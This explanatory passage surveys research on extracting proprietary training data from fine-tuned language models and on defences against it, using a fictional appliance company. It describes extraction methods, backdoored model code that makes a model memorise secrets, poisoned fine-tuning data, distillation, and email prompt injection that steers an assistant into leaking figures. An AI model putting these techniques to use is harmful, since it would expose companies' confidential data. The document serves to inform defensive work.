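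The attacker also needs the exact text that comes before the secret. Szep and colleagues call this a worst case, in which the attacker already holds part of the training data, for instance records with the names blacked out. This is plausible, since the intruders at Fireworks got parts of datasets as well as unfinished models. Brellow's letters are even easier to get, because Brellow sent them to customers who had complained about their ovens.

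The study assumes an attacker who can only send questions, such as an outsider trying to recover training examples through an ordinary chat. A thief with the weights can do more, because anyone running a model can read the probability it assigns to each possible next word. In the smallest Llama model, fine-tuning raised the probabilities of the names in the hospital records.

Suppose the thief takes the sentence "As a gesture of goodwill, we can refund up to" from an old letter and runs it through both models. The base model gives €200, €300 and €500 a 6% probability each. If the stolen model gives €200 and €500 5% each but €300 42%, the thief has probably found the refund limit. These figures are invented, and the study didn't test this on working rules. But comparing the models would avoid the problem with steered letters, in which the thief can't tell a real amount from one the model made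 up.

A model could reveal a procedure without having memorised a single sentence about it, because a thief can use a paraphrase of a working rule but needs a name to be exactly right.

Szep and colleagues compared four ways of reducing memorisation. The best known, differential privacy, limits how much any single document can change the weights and adds random noise. It cut the average number of correct names from 46 to 27 on the smallest Llama model, but didn't reduce it on the 8-billion-weight model. On that larger model, further training that rewarded the model for preferring text with the names removed cut the number from 48 to 3. Another method, which tried to discourage the model from learning names during fine-tuning, increased leakage on the smallest model. Without being given the first letter, that model had produced one correct name before the method was applied and produced 2,006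 with it.

These defences weren't tested against someone who holds the weights. Training a model to leave names out may hide them without removing them, and a thief could train the model further to undo this.

Brellow could avoid much of the problem by replacing the amounts and customers' names in the four thousand letters with blanks before training. The assistant could then look up the current refund limit when Priya asks. The stolen weights might still show that Brellow offers credit first, because the company trained the model to do that.

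## Recovering training examples by questioning a fine-tuned model

Someone without the weights can still try to recover Brellow's training data by asking the model questions. Suppose Brellow lets its 200 outside repairers use its fine-tuned model through a chat page. A competitor who borrows a repairer's login can send the model a complaint about an oven. The reply will resemble the letters the model learned from but seldom copy one, so the competitor has to work out which parts come from Brellow.

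### What the attacker needs

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li and Wang (2025) studied models trained on pairs of instructions and responses, a common format for fine-tuning an assistant. At Brellow, the instruction could be a customer's complaint and the response Brellow's letter. Their attacker can't see the model's weights but can see the probability of each token in its answer. The attacker knows at least part of the instruction and tries to recover the response, or the other way round.

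An attacker can easily get part of the instruction at Brellow, because customers know their own complaints and anyone can guess the common ones. An attacker who doesn't know what a model was trained on can often find out. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), software identified the subject of a model's training data from the model's answers alone in 23 of 36 cases. Working out the complaint from a response is harder, because "We will send an engineer" could answer hundreds of complaints.

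Li and Wang also checked whether 14 companies that sell access to models offered token probabilities. Thirteen documented a way to get them, but only 8, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, returned them. A company that builds its own chat page doesn't have to pass the probabilities on to users.

Hiding the probabilities makes the attack harder but still possible. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who trains a small model on the target's answers, then uses the small model's probabilities to search for secrets. This requires far fewer questions to the target.

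### Following the model's second choice

Li and Wang started by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, asking it 10,000 questions and comparing its answers with the responses used in training. No answer matched exactly. But when they gave the model the correct response up to a certain point, it predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time.

These results are consistent because one different word changes everything that follows. If each token independently had an 83% chance of being right, the chance of getting 25 right in a row would be 0.83²⁵, or about 1%. The attack therefore looks for places where an answer may have diverged from the training text.

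Suppose Brellow also trained its model on questions from new service staff and their supervisor's answers. One employee asked what to do when a customer returns an oven after forty days, and the supervisor answered, "Offer store credit first, then refund up to €300." The attacker asks the same question and gets a generic reply about receipts. Two words in the reply had relatively low probabilities, "Check" with 46% and "receipt" with 60%.

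The attack marks up to ten tokens with a probability below 80%. At each one, it substitutes the model's second choice, then has both the fine-tuned model and a public base model continue from there.

| Opening words | Fine-tuned model's answer | Base model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Check the receipt and ask for photos. | Check the receipt and the warranty. |
| "Check the date" | Check the date of purchase and ask for photos. | Check the date on the warranty. |
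| "Offer" | Offer store credit first, then refund up to €300. | Offer the customer a repair. |

The base model has never seen Brellow's data, so the attacker should focus on the answer where the two models differ most, which is the line about store credit.

The software keeps two of the fine-tuned model's answers. One is the answer closest to the base model's answers, here probably the one about the receipt. The other is the answer least like the fine-tuned model's other answers, here the one about store credit. In tests where the attacker knew the instruction, the answer closest to the base model's matched the training text better in 54% of cases. An unusual answer is therefore only a clue, and the attacker still has to decide which of the two to believe.

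*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes a similar comparison that doesn't use a base model. The attacker asks the fine-tuned model for a named person's date of birth, then compares the probabilities of possible dates with their probabilities after a neutral opening such as "The date of birth is". A date that is much more likely when the person is named probably comes from that person's record. In tests on medical and legal conversations with invented personal details, even a little knowledge of the person's circumstances helped the attack considerably. An attacker could try the same method to find the discount Brellow gives a particular retailer.

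### How close the recovered text comes

For their main tests, Li and Wang trained one model on 3,000 programming examples and another on 3,000 maths examples. They measured how similar the recovered text was to the original with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short word sequences two texts share. As a stricter test, they checked whether the recovered text contained at least 25 consecutive tokens from the original. The table compares their attack with plain questioning and with DSR, an earlier method designed for sequences of five tokens.

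| Training data and what the attacker knows | Plain questions, BLEU | DSR, BLEU | Li and Wang, BLEU | Li and Wang, 25-token test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, whole instruction | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.676 | 0.795 |
| Programming, a quarter of its words | 0.569 | 0.579 | 0.614 | 0.588 |
| Maths, whole instruction | 0.390 | 0.413 | 0.445 | 0.151 |
| Maths, a quarter of its words | 0.227 | 0.245 | 0.296 | 0.049 |

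On average, the attack scored 9.96% higher than plain questions and 5.73% higher than DSR, which needed 6.4 times as much computing. Both gains are relative. In the third row, for instance, the BLEU score rises from 0.390 to 0.445, a 14% improvement but an absolute increase of only 0.055.

The best results come fairly close to the original. In one example, the attack rebuilt most of a stopwatch program and scored 0.81, while plain questioning produced only sample code for using it and scored 0.01. But programs that do the same job tend to look alike, and plain questioning already scored 0.774 on the 25-token test for programming. Li and Wang give no score for the model before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from the training examples.

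The test closest to Brellow's letters used a model trained on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. With the whole instruction, the attack scored 0.31, compared with 0.21 for plain questions. At a score of 0.31, an attacker might recognise the subject and some phrases of a letter, but could not quote it.

BLEU also says little about the details a company most wants to hide, since a wrong refund limit would barely lower the score.

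The attacker doesn't need to know which base model Brellow used. When Li and Wang replaced the correct base model with one from another developer, the BLEU score fell only from 0.465 to 0.463 or 0.455, depending on the replacement.

### Training a rival on the answers

A competitor may not care about the exact wording if the recovered examples are good enough to train its own assistant. Li and Wang tested this by fine-tuning new models on the recovered pairs and giving them standard programming and maths tests. These models did 9.41% better than models trained on the results of plain questioning, and 11.52% better than those trained on DSR's results. These are relative gains; with 9,000 maths examples, the score rose from 10.99 to 12.53.

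Closer copies didn't always make better training data. Some models did better when the attacker had known only part of each instruction rather than all of it. A rival's assistant could therefore learn to offer store credit first even if the rival never recovered any of Brellow's sentences.

Companies that copy a whole model's abilities from its answers, which the industry calls distillation, usually have no interest in particular training examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the copying of Claude by three Chinese companies at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 and MiniMax for over 13 million. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds that such companies send requests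 through several providers and resellers to avoid detection. China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

A company's fine-tuned model covers a much narrower subject, so copying it takes fewer questions. Li and Wang's attack would need up to eleven requests for each of Brellow's four thousand letters, one for the first answer and up to ten for the alternatives. That is at most 44,000 requests, less than a third of DeepSeek's number. Brellow would probably notice a single repairer sending that many, but might not notice one who tried a few hundred complaints.

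### Leaks prepared before the training

Li and Wang's attack can recover only the training data that the fine-tuned model happened to retain. An attacker who interferes earlier may be able to make the model retain more. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) showed that the creator of a free model can prepare it so that questioning it later reveals the data other companies used to fine-tune it. Two papers from 2026 describe attackers who do not alter the model itself.

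Many free models come with program code that a company has to run to use them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, hid instructions in this code that made the model memorise passwords, digital keys and similar secrets during fine-tuning. Once the company put the model into service, an outsider could get the secrets back from its text answers, even if the company had done all its training on computers with no internet connection.

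The researchers planted artificial secrets in three sets of training data and recovered over 98% of them character for character. The success rate dropped to 67% when the training data contained nearly twice as many secrets. The models performed 1% to 3% worse on their ordinary tasks. Four code scanners found nothing, and AI reviewers failed to recognise the theft in 30 attempts.

This attack is a bigger threat to Brellow's passwords than to its procedures, because the attacker has to decide in advance what a secret looks like. That is easy for a digital key but hard for a refund rule written in ordinary prose. Li and colleagues recommend that companies stop running downloaded model code by default and remove passwords from their training data. The first recommendation limits a company's choice of models, since nearly half of the 60 leading text models on Hugging Face require such code.

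*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) examines companies that train models on material from many contributors. The attacker contributes a few ordinary-looking examples that make the model more likely to repeat other people's questions. Later, the attacker sees only the model's text output and doesn't know which base model the company used.

The researchers added 100 planted examples to 5,040 genuine ones. In the maths test with the largest increase, the share of other people's questions that the model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%. The base model had reproduced only 0.04%, so nearly all of the leak came from the fine-tuning. In the weakest case, the share rose only from 1.19% to 1.28%. The attack took roughly 40,000 answers from each model. The best filter for suspicious training data found only 39% of the planted examples.

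Furukawa and Oprea then sent the recovered questions to the model and trained a copy on its replies. When they compared each model's replies with the genuine ones, the base model scored 24.0 out of 100 on BLEU, the copy 31.0 and the original fine-tuned model 32.5. A copy made without planted examples scored 30.3, so the planting added little. The test favoured the attacker because the researchers picked the recovered questions that most resembled the genuine ones, which a real attacker would not have.

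Brellow could face this attack if it trained its model on customer chats, since anyone can pose as a customer. That attacker would control the questions but not the assistant's replies. When the researchers limited the attacker in this way, the share of questions recovered in the same maths test was 3.5% instead of 8.4%.

### Changing what the service reveals

Li and Wang's own defence falsifies the probabilities. Whenever the model produces a token, the service raises the probability of the most likely token to a random value above the attacker's cut-off of 80%. The attacker then never sees a probability low enough to branch off. The model's most likely answer stays the same. When the service picked tokens with some randomness, as chat services usually do, results on a programming test mostly stayed within 3% of the original.

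This defence is not guaranteed to work. The service has to know the attacker's cut-off, which Li and Wang think it could infer from the pattern of requests. They also concede that an attacker could estimate the true probabilities by asking for the next token repeatedly from several accounts and counting the results. That would take many more requests, which the service might notice.

The large AI companies have concentrated on preventing distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes protections for the reasoning its models write before answering. In an internal test, attempts to extract this reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against an older model and 0.2% of the time against a newer one with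 updated safeguards. Brellow can't hide the refund rule in the same way, because Priya needs to see it in the answer.

### Changing the training

Furukawa and Oprea found that fewer questions leaked when the company trained the model only to produce the responses, not to predict the questions. Planted examples still increased leakage in most of their tests.

Differential privacy completely stopped the attack through tampered code, but it removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. A company also could not rely on it, because the tampered code runs during training and could switch the protection off.

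*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, February 2026) proposes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The company splits its training data in half, fine-tunes one model on each half, and combines their predictions so that a token gets a high probability only if both models give it a high probability.

Suppose a letter in the first half offers a retailer a special refund of €300. When asked about the retailer, the first model gives €300 a probability of 91% and nine other amounts 1% each. The second model, which was not trained on the letter, gives all ten amounts 10%. These probabilities come from an example by Segal and colleagues, with the euro amounts added here. If the software took the lower probability for each amount and rescaled the results to total 100%, €300 would still get 53%.

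Their method first divides each probability by the model's typical probability, which is the geometric mean of all ten:

relative probability = p / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀)^(1/10)

For the first model, the mean is about 0.016, so €300 gets a relative probability of 58 and each of the other nine amounts gets 0.64. For the second model, all ten amounts get 1. The lower of the two models' values is 1 for €300 and 0.64 for each other amount. After rescaling, €300 has a probability of 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.64), or about 15%, which barely stands out from the other amounts at 9% each.

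Real models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, and fine-tuning slightly shifts the probabilities of nearly all of them. The method therefore uses each fine-tuned model's values for only the ten most important tokens at each step and the base model's values for the rest.

In one test, the researchers trained models on invented names with ten-digit identity numbers. An unprotected model revealed 73% of the numbers in full, and the protected one fewer than 0.1%. In another test, an attacker tried to recover summaries of maths papers one token at a time, and guessed 84% of the tokens correctly without protection and 46% with it. The attacker guessed 38% correctly for summaries that the model had never seen, so a little of the training text still leaked despite the protection.

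Segal and colleagues found no loss of quality. The protected model predicted the next word in new maths summaries correctly 50% of the time, compared with 47% for the unprotected one. But the unprotected model had trained on only half the data, and had gone through it 50 times to encourage memorisation, so the test doesn't show how the method compares with one model trained normally on everything. A company using the method would also have to run three models for every answer, though they can run at the same time on one graphics processor.

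The guarantee limits how much more likely the protected model is to produce a token than a similar model that never saw the example. It holds only if at least one of the two models trained without the example or anything equivalent to it. Concluding that the attacker can learn little also requires assuming that no attacker can do much better than compare those two probabilities. The guarantee covers only people who question the model, since a thief who copied the weights could question the first model on its own.

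The method protects an example only if one half of the training data lacks it. That can work for a single retailer's discount or a customer's name, but not for the ordinary refund limit, which appears in hundreds of Brellow's letters. Both halves would contain the limit, so both models would favour €300 and the combined answer would reveal it. Segal and colleagues suggest putting similar examples in the same half, but then the combined model would mostly lose the rule, and Priya would no longer get the right answer. If Brellow wants its model to keep a common rule, it has to protect the rule by limiting who may use the model.

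## Microsoft's rule for who may use a model trained on company files

Bhatt and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who described the email attack on Alice, propose that a company let someone use a fine-tuned model only if that person has permission to open every document used to train it. If Brellow trained a model on the returns handbook and the supplier margins, the six buyers could use it, but Priya couldn't.

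Bhatt and colleagues assume that a model may reveal any of its training data, word for word or as a paraphrase, so their rule restricts the model to people who could have read the originals. The rule doesn't stop the model from revealing the data, but a buyer who gets it to reveal a supplier's margin learns only what she could have looked up. The rule also limits what a company can train a model on. If Brellow wants a model for the whole service desk, it may train it only on documents that everyone on the service desk can open.

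### The case against filters

Bhatt and colleagues call most other defences probabilistic, because they stop some leaks and miss others. A permission check is deterministic, so the same person asking for the same document always gets the same result.

Some companies clean their data before training, for instance by deleting names and repeated passages. This makes the model less likely to repeat a particular sentence. But the secret in a set of personnel files may be the pay policy behind hundreds of decisions, and deleting the names doesn't remove that policy from the data.

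Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks the answers instead. It can recognise a bank card number, but it can't determine which training document an answer came from or whether the person asking may open that document. For example, the head of personnel may read "Buyers get a 4% bonus", but the same answer is a leak if Priya reads it.

Differential privacy is harder to dismiss because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one document barely changes the probability of any outcome. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

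P(outcome with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Suppose ε is 0.1 and one of Brellow's letters mentions a special refund for a retailer. Since e^0.1 is about 1.1, that letter can make the model at most about 10% more likely to mention the refund.

If forty letters mention the refund, together they can make an answer up to e^(40 × 0.1), or about 55, times as likely. An answer that would have a 1% chance without the letters could have a 55% chance with them, and the guarantee would still hold. To protect all forty letters as strongly as a single one, Brellow would need an ε of 0.0025, which would require so much noise that the model could learn little. Company secrets are often spread over many related documents, so Bhatt and colleagues consider this kind of protection unworkable.

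Bhatt and colleagues argue about guarantees and don't measure how often filters fail. *ARBITER* (2025) tests a different setting, in which language models check questions and answers against the user's role. The system made the right access decision 85% of the time on artificial test data. Some of the errors may have been refusals to people who were entitled to an answer, but a company could hardly rely on such a filter alone to protect its pay files. For something less sensitive, such as a refund rule, a filter that missed one leak in ten thousand might be good enough.

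Deterministic checks can fail too. For weeks, a coding error disabled one such check, Microsoft's rule against summarising labelled emails, in two mail folders. Permission checks still have an advantage, because engineers can find and fix such an error, whereas nobody can say exactly which wording will get past a classifier.

### A grid of people and documents

A company that follows the rule has to decide which documents to train on and who may then use the model. Suppose a team has five members, A to E, and four documents.

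| Document | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Incident checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay bands | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

A choice of people and documents is safe if the cell for every pairing of a chosen person and a chosen document is marked "yes". If those rows and columns are placed side by side, the cells form a full rectangle. Mathematicians call this a biclique, meaning that every person is linked to every document.

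A model for all five people could learn only from the handbook, while only person A could use a model trained on all four documents. Bhatt and colleagues call this a trade-off between entity coverage, the share of people who can use the model, and document coverage, the share of documents it learns from. They rule out a separate model for each employee as too expensive.

If the IT department has already chosen the users, the software can go through the documents once and keep those that every user may open. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the rectangle with the most cells. This problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Five people can form 31 different groups, and each new employee roughly doubles that number.

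Their shortcut uses the existing access lists. For each distinct list, the software finds all the documents that everyone on it may open, then adds anyone else who may open all of them. It discards rectangles with too few people or documents and picks the largest one left. The four documents here have three distinct lists, so there are three candidates.

| Starting list | Documents that everyone on it may open | Cells |
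|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Handbook | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| A, B, C | Handbook, pricing procedure, incident checklist | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| A, D | Handbook, pay bands | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The software would therefore train a model on the first three documents and give it to A, B and C.

The shortcut can miss the largest rectangle. If one document is open to A, B and C and another to A, B and D, the largest rectangle is A and B with both documents, which has four cells. But neither document has an access list of only A and B, so the software finds only rectangles of three cells. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to be uncommon, because in most companies a few lists govern many documents. A miss reduces coverage but doesn't leak anything, because everyone in a rectangle the software considers may read all the documents in it.

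Counting cells is also a crude way to choose a useful model. An entry on an access list can be a whole group, so a department of 200 people may count the same as one person. Nine cells of old canteen menus also outweigh four cells of pricing rules, because every cell counts equally. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that future versions give more weight to important people and documents.

### When the permissions are wrong

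Suppose someone shares the pay bands with all staff by mistake. The list with A and D disappears, leaving two candidates. The rectangle for all five people grows to two documents and 10 cells, and the one for A, B and C grows to four documents and 12 cells. The software picks the larger one and trains the model on the pay bands, so B and C can ask the model about their colleagues' pay. The software has followed the rule exactly, but its guarantee depends on the permissions being correct.

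Correcting the access list for the pay bands doesn't remove the pay bands from the model's weights. Once only A and D may open them, A is the only person who may open all four documents, so under the rule B and C must lose access to the model. The company then has to choose between keeping a model that only A can use and paying for another round of training. With an ordinary search assistant, B and C would have lost access only to the pay bands.

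Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong or change, and they leave both problems for future work. This is a serious gap because many companies share files too widely. But ignoring permissions would let everyone see the pay bands, even when the access lists were correct.

### How Copilot Tuning applies the rule

Bhatt and colleagues say that Microsoft has built their first version of the method into Copilot Tuning, which lets large companies fine-tune models on their own files. The person making a model chooses a SharePoint location and enters the people or groups who will use the model. According to Microsoft, the software then checks the documents' access lists, which can take up to 24 hours, and leaves out any file that the chosen groups can't open. If the maker names nobody, only the maker can use the model.

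The software may also suggest more groups that could have access. This helps when the permissions are right, but it can spread a mistake. If a maker in the example chose only the handbook and the wrongly shared pay bands, the software could suggest giving all five people access to the model.

Microsoft's documentation also shows how the rule can lapse after training:

- The software copies the chosen files and records who may open them at that moment. Microsoft says that later changes to the files' permissions don't apply to the model automatically, so an administrator has to change the model's permissions separately.
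- DLP and retention policies on the original files don't cover the copy, according to Microsoft.
- The owner of a tuned assistant can change who it is shared with at any time. Microsoft's guide for administrators doesn't say whether the software checks the new users against the training documents.

Suppose C moved from pricing to marketing in June, and the company removed C from the pricing procedure's access list that day. If nobody updated the model's access list too, C could still ask the model about prices in September.

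Microsoft also describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred behaviour, to teach a tuned model to avoid retrieving text from sensitive sources. That might be a useful extra precaution, but Bhatt and colleagues reject this kind of probabilistic defence.

Brellow couldn't have used Copilot Tuning anyway, because the preview required at least 5,000 Copilot licences. According to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft planned to pause tuning by 20 August 2026 while moving it to another product, Copilot Studio. It planned to make the new version generally available from December. Models that customers had already tuned were to keep working.

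### What people outside the group lose

In the example, D and E can't use the model trained for A, B and C. D can still open the pay bands, and an ordinary assistant can search them for D using D's current permissions. D loses only what training adds, such as a model that applies the company's rules without a reminder.

Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) suggests that this loss can be large. It announces a related product under Ranveer Chandra, one of the paper's co-authors, with the same rule about who may use the models. Microsoft's personnel department reports that the share of tasks completed successfully rose from 13% to 87% after tuning. If most of that gain came from training the model, an employee without access to the tuned model would have an assistant that completed about one task in eight. But Microsoft doesn't describe the tasks or say how many it tested, and the product also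 changes the assistant's tools and instructions.

The same announcement says that the accounting firm EY plans to give a tuned advisory assistant to 75,000 tax professionals. Under the rule, all of them would need permission to open every document in the model's training data. The training data could probably include tax law and general guidance, but it would have to exclude a client's file if only a dozen people could open it.

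A company could train several overlapping models, such as one for A, B and C, and another, trained on the handbook, for everyone. Each extra model costs money to train and update. Companies may also be tempted to widen a document's access list so that more people can use the model, which would satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose.

### Emails and documents with several participants

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same idea to retrieval. In their email example, Bob's hidden instructions make Alice's assistant look up a project's revenue and encode it in the date of a meeting. They argue that software can't reliably recognise such instructions, because a request from Alice's manager for the same figure might use the same words and differ only in who receives the answer.

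They also examine a defence called CaMeL, which sets the assistant's steps based on the user's request so that text it reads later can't add new ones. Alice has asked for a reply to Bob, so searching her mailbox and writing a draft are permitted steps. They argue that the attack still works because Bob's instructions only change what the assistant searches for and which date it writes.

Microsoft's solution is to check permissions before any text reaches the model. When the assistant drafts Alice's reply to Bob, it may use only text both of them can open. If Bob has copied in Charlie, Charlie must be able to open the text too. In a shared document, the software has to check the permissions of everyone who can read it.

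If some of the text fails the check and Alice reviews the draft, the assistant may ask for her consent to use that text. She would have a good chance of noticing the attack, because a request to use a revenue report in a message about a meeting would look odd. An assistant that sends emails by itself must leave the text out.

The same applies to fine-tuned models. In the grid, A and B could use the model trained for A, B and C when they write together. If D joined them, the handbook would be the only document all three could open, so the assistant would have to switch to a model trained on the handbook alone or to a public model, which can make it much less useful to A and B.

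The drawbacks are greatest in work with outsiders. Customers can't open the returns handbook, so the assistant would have to ask Priya before using it in a reply. If she sees the same request sixty times a day, she will probably click "yes" without reading it. An attacker could then ask for another part of the handbook, such as the goodwill budget, and her consent might cover that too.

Priya could instead ask the assistant about the rule in a chat where she is the only participant and write the reply herself. At an extra minute per email, that would add an hour a day. Brellow could save most of that time by writing a separate page of return terms that customers may read and letting the assistant quote from it.

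Some researchers would give each participant a different answer instead of one that everyone may read. In *Harness-MU* (2026), the software tells a planning model which users have permission, and the planner prepares a separate response for each. Users without permission get a polite refusal and an offer of other help. This would let Alice's colleagues keep using their own documents when Bob joined a chat, but it doesn't help with a single email or document that everyone reads. The protection also relies partly on a written instruction that tells the planner never to grant access to the wrong user or include the secret in its plan. In the design tested in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the model itself decides what to place where other users can see it, so there is no deterministic check.

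It is less clear whether the rule would have stopped EchoLeak, in which a stranger's email made Copilot put data into the address of an image. Bhatt and colleagues count anyone involved in the interaction as a participant. If that means only the people meant to see the answer, the only participant was Priya, who could open everything Copilot used, so the check would have passed. If it also includes the sender of every email that the search finds, the check would have blocked the attack. But then a single newsletter among the search results would stop Copilot from using any internal document unless the software removed it first.

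### Designs that let everyone share one model

Bhatt and colleagues control who can use a whole model. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem, that a company's access rules break down when it trains one model on several departments' files. It proposes models that everyone can use but that give each person only the answers those rules allow.

A common method is to train a separate adapter for each group. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, in *Secure LLM inference*, a post for IBM's developers, describe software that picks the adapter according to the user's role. This can satisfy Microsoft's rule if each adapter learns only from documents that its users may open. D and E could then use the same base model as A, B and C, with adapters trained on documents that D and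 E may open. However, separate adapters scale poorly when permissions change, according to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) builds the separation into the model. Some language models consist partly of many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Huang and Singh froze such a model and added new experts trained on separate material. Software outside the conversation controls whether a user may use the new experts, so nothing the user types can change the decision. If the permission is missing or garbled, the model does not use the new experts.

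The researchers ran 64 scenarios in which users claimed false roles, sent faulty permissions or tried similar tricks. In all 96 cases where the software should have refused access, the model used none of the private experts. An adapter with an ordinary off switch still ran 1,225 times when it should have been off, though only 0.04% as often as it ran when allowed.

On 75 tasks that required a software tool, the model succeeded 72.0% of the time with the private experts and 50.7% without them. On 160 harder problems, the experts made no real difference (14.4% with, 15.0% without). The private material consisted of examples of tool use, not company secrets, and Huang and Singh didn't test several private groups at once. A company would still need something like Microsoft's rule to decide who may use each set of experts.

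In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model read restricted text and then steer what it writes. They gave models the same medical questions and documents under different permissions and recorded how the models' activations changed. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the change. Their software learns a small adjustment along such directions for each permission level and applies it while the model answers.

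This allows finer control than a rule about whole documents. An accountant and a doctor could ask about the same patient record, and each would get only the fields they are allowed to see. Under Microsoft's rule, the accountant would get nothing from that record until someone split it into separate files. But between 0.0% and 2.5% of the test answers still revealed restricted information, depending on the setting.

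### If someone steals the model

Bhatt and colleagues don't discuss theft of the model. The company's access lists don't control who uses a stolen copy, so a thief can use the extraction methods that the rule makes pointless for authorised staff.

The rule still limits the loss from a stolen model, because it limits what each model is trained on. Someone who stole the model made for A, B and C could learn about the handbook, the pricing procedure and the incident checklist, but not the pay bands. If the company had ignored permissions and trained one model on everything, the thief could learn about all four. Searching for the largest rectangle increases the possible loss, though, because every extra document that the group can open makes the rectangle larger. A company worried about theft should train on fewer documents than the rule allows.

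The designs with one shared model are weaker here because their controls work only while the company runs the software. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), which uses secret keys in the prompt to select an adapter, acknowledges that this doesn't control what the adapter has learned. Huang and Singh assume that the attacker can't alter the weights or the computer that runs the model. Someone who stole their model could switch on the private experts. If a company stored each group's adapter separately, a thief who took one would at least get only what that adapter had learned.

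Copilot Tuning creates another target for thieves because Microsoft keeps a copy of the training files while the tuned assistant is active, for up to two years. Microsoft says it stores each customer's copy separately and that its own staff have no access by default. An intruder who got in could read the pricing procedure without having to question a model. The copy is deleted along with the assistant, so deleting assistants that staff no longer use reduces this risk.
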